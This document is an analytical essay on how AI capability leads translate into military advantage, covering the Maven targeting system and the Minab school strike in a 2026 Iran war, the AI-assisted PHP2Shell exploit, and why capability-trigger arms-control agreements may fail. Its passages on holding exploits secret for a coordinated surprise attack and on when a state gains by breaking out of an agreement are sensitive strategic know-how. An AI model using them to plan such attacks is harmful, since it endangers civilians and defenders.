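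Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations will determine how fast AI has effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence will follow. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Much of war consists of open-ended tasks, such as planning a campaign, whose results nobody can judge until the campaign is over.

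The disagreement is about whether a state can turn a lead in capability into military value before its rival catches up. Suppose one state obtains a new AI system eight months before its rival, and its forces need 18 months to learn to use it. The rival's forces need only 12 months because they have watched and copied the leader. The leader is then ready after 18 months and the rival after 20, so the lead shrinks from eight months to two. If the rival's forces needed only nine months, they would be ready first, after 17 months.

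An attack on a computer network may need no reorganisation, in which case the leader keeps the whole eight-month lead. Kapoor and his co-authors are therefore more convincing about command systems and missile defence than about cyberattacks. A superintelligent AI might well draw up the plans for reorganising and train the staff, as a believer in decisive leads could argue, but a missile defence would still need radars, interceptors and factories to make them.

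Past leads in AI were short. Lamberth and Scharre report that open-source equivalents of the models GPT-3 and DALL·E appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals. A secret project might keep its lead longer.

### Two sides that both expect to win

Governments may also go to war because they have misjudged who is ahead. AI capabilities can't be counted the way planes and missiles can, and Rendall and colleagues call existing assessments of them imprecise and frequently wrong. Two governments could therefore study the same evidence and disagree about which of them is stronger. A secret cyberattack might already have crippled one of them without its knowledge. Both could enter a war believing they had a good chance of winning.

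Disagreement about who would win a war can leave two states with no settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose they dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 15 in a war, whoever wins. If they agree that the stronger has a 60 percent chance of winning, it expects 45 from a war and the weaker expects 25. Any settlement that gives the stronger state between 45 and 75 leaves both better off than fighting. If each instead puts its own chance at 70 percent, each expects 55 from a war, and no division of the 100 gives both that much.

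War between nuclear powers would be much more destructive. If it did 100 in damage to each side, neither of the optimists would fight, because each would expect a net loss of 30. Confidence in AI removes this protection only if a government believes that AI can stop or destroy the enemy's missiles. The belief need not be true. As Rendall and colleagues point out, even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

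They also give reasons to think a preventive attack is unlikely. Many policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. This depends on officials continuing to believe that little is at stake, so better information about AI's value could make an attack more likely. Uncertainty about the balance of power is dangerous when both sides are optimistic about their chances, but it may restrain them when one of them is in fact about to win.

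### The Maven system in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that runs on software from Palantir and uses AI to help find targets. In the first 24 hours the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets and killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). After a month they had struck 13,000 targets.

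It is not known how much of this AI achieved. Measuring Maven's contribution would require knowing how many targets the same aircraft and missiles would have hit if officers had used older methods. The first day is a particularly poor guide, because planners can prepare an opening attack long in advance. The average fell to about 400 targets a day over the rest of the month. Maven had presumably not slowed down, so something else was probably limiting the pace, such as the supply of weapons or of targets worth hitting. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted.

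Finding targets faster is of little use to an army that has run out of them. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States had not won a conclusive victory. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. This is a fair criticism of anyone who cited 1,000 targets as proof of Maven's value. Maven may still have had value, however, since the war might have gone worse without it.

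On the first day missiles also hit a girls' elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. The site had changed, but the military's intelligence record had not kept up, as Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, explains. The role of AI is in dispute:

- Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review, who blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays these findings under a headline that names only one of the four causes.
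- Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both accounts may be true.
- Palantir says that there is no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September.

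An analyst working by hand from the same record might have chosen the same building. AI would have made the mistake more likely if its speed left people less time to check, but it need not have had that effect. Checking 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people. An army can supply that many people if it has not cut the staff who do this work and if somebody orders the checks. The software and the reported staff cuts may both have contributed to the mistake, and nobody outside the Pentagon's review has the evidence to separate their effects. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November.

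After the school strike, the command in charge tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Critics cite the same strike as a warning against relying on AI. Larry Lewis, a former American government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that a military cannot know whether its AI tools are helping unless it assesses the effects of the operations that use them. Public evidence suggests that Maven's owner still cannot determine the system's military value after nine months of war.

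### The PHP flaws of October 2026

AI's contribution is easier to isolate in a case from the civilian internet. In 2024 researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites. Nobody could exploit the bugs, so the maintainers left them alone, according to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*. In early August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help turn the same bugs into an attack that could seize control of a computer running PHP. People had studied these bugs and given up, which allows a comparison of results before and after AI, though only a rough one because Calif brought new experts as well as a new tool.

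A working group kept the discovery secret for about ten weeks while it prepared a repair. According to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026), the repair involved about 200 files and more than 10,000 lines of new code. The secret began to leak on 20 October, when the flaws' reference numbers appeared on forums with a severity score of 10 out of 10, although the real score was 9.2. Calif then accidentally published a video of its own attack. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, released its repairs on 21 October, and many people expected a wave of break-ins.

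Attackers first tried to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before the patches (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). On 26 October the American cybersecurity agency confirmed that some attackers had succeeded. Researchers had still seen no mass exploitation (Alspach, 2026, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*).

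The most serious known case of exploitation was small and careful. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) summarises an investigation by the security firm Dream, which suspects a Chinese group. The attackers listed about 19,000 firewalls reachable from the internet, narrowed the list to 240 in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and broke into 24. They had built a version of the attack for that make of firewall and had to combine it with a second flaw to gain full control. Two of the firewalls appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government, where the attackers also took passwords and a map of the network. Another firm, GreyNoise, had seen at least six successful attacks.

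The fear of mass attacks was therefore exaggerated, at least for the first weeks. The flaws were harder to exploit than people expected because most attacks had to be adapted to a particular system. The largest hosting companies had also received the fixes before the public. Fear probably helped too, by leading people to prepare, as it had when British officials who expected terrible air raids organised shelters. Whittaker, who admits he expected mass break-ins, thinks they were avoided partly by luck.

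The count of successful attacks may still rise. On 22 of the 24 firewalls, the intruders only left themselves a way back in, which they may not use for months. Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026) estimates that nearly 30 million servers were still unpatched two weeks after the patches were released. Irei was still asking in December, in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), whether the alarm had been a real emergency or an overreaction.

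Even a final count would be a poor measure of the flaws' military value, because Calif reported them to the people who could repair PHP. A state preparing for war would have kept them secret. It could have spent those ten weeks adapting the attack to targets of its choice, then used it everywhere on the same night against unrepaired machines. The October figures measure the flaws' value to attackers after defenders had a head start. Nobody knows how much more valuable the flaws would have been without it, although the need to adapt each attack suggests that "70 percent of websites" was never a realistic target.

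The episode also shows how little the owner of a weapon can know about its rivals. Some skilled attackers had the method before the public did, and Whittaker says they had either stolen it or found it themselves. A government that had kept the flaws secret as a weapon could have tested the attack on its own copy of PHP and known within hours that it worked, but it would not have known whether its enemy was running the same test.

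### When the trigger fires

States that agree to halt AI development once it reaches a certain capability choose that threshold before they know the capability's military value. The first state to reach it may then learn that value before the others do.

In a hypothetical case, two states are equally likely to be the first to develop a capability. It has an 80 percent chance of proving useless and a 20 percent chance of being worth 50 to the first state and making the other lose 50, so the average stake is 10. Racing costs each state 3, so both sign an agreement not to race, as in the earlier two-state example. A state that later broke the agreement would lose 15 through sanctions and damaged trust, which seems enough to deter it when the average stake is 10.

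| When the trigger fires | Capability proves useless (80%) | Capability proves valuable (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's result if it halts | 0 | 0 |
| Leader's result if it breaks out | −15 | +35 |
| Leader's choice | Halt | Break out |

The halt succeeds four times in five, but only when there was no capability worth stopping. For the halt to hold in the remaining case, the penalty would have to exceed 50. Negotiators who base penalties on a capability's average value will therefore set them much too low.

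An obvious objection is that the leader may not learn the value so soon. The United States could not settle what Maven was worth in nine months of fighting, so a state that had just built a better command system would be guessing too. For capabilities of that kind, a good deal of the uncertainty survives the trigger, and the leader may have as much reason to halt as it had to sign. (It may also guess too high and break out for nothing.)

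The owner of a software attack can learn its value much faster, by running it against a copy of the target. This creates a problem for treaty drafters, who need triggers based on capabilities that inspectors can test quickly and clearly. The owners of those capabilities will also be the first to discover that they have something worth keeping.

Several existing proposals for controlling AI are relevant here, although none of those discussed below was originally designed for capability triggers. Lamberth and Scharre consider limits on computing power, which work best while a developer is still training a model. Such a limit would stop work before anyone had the capability, so no leader would have learned its value. But the limit would need constant revision. Between 2012 and 2021, the computing power needed to reach a given standard of image recognition halved every nine months. At that rate,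 a limit that was right on the day of signing would be 16 times too high three years later, and the states would have to negotiate each reduction knowing more about who was ahead.

Another proposal would increase the penalty for breaking out of the agreement. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Fujimoto and Benz describe, any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. A credible threat of sabotage could deter a leader that a penalty of 15 would not. But the rivals would have to notice the attempt in time, and this is doubtful when they cannot see what a model can do. Rendall and colleagues are unsure that cyberattacks would stop a rival's programme, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres would risk the war that the agreement was meant to prevent.

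Fujimoto and Benz think the time for AI arms control may not have come yet, and discuss confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of limits. Openness could shorten the period in which only the leader knows what it has. If outside testers examined every large model during training and reported to all parties at once, the leader would lose much of its advance knowledge. But it would still want to keep a capability worth 50, and its rival would know exactly which capability to fear.

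States could also promise a reward to whichever of them stops first. If they fixed the reward at signing, they could base it only on the average value, and a reward of 10 on top of a penalty of 15 would not be enough to stop a leader that had found something worth 50. If they left the amount open until the trigger fired, the leader could demand as much as it liked, and the other side could not tell whether it was bluffing.
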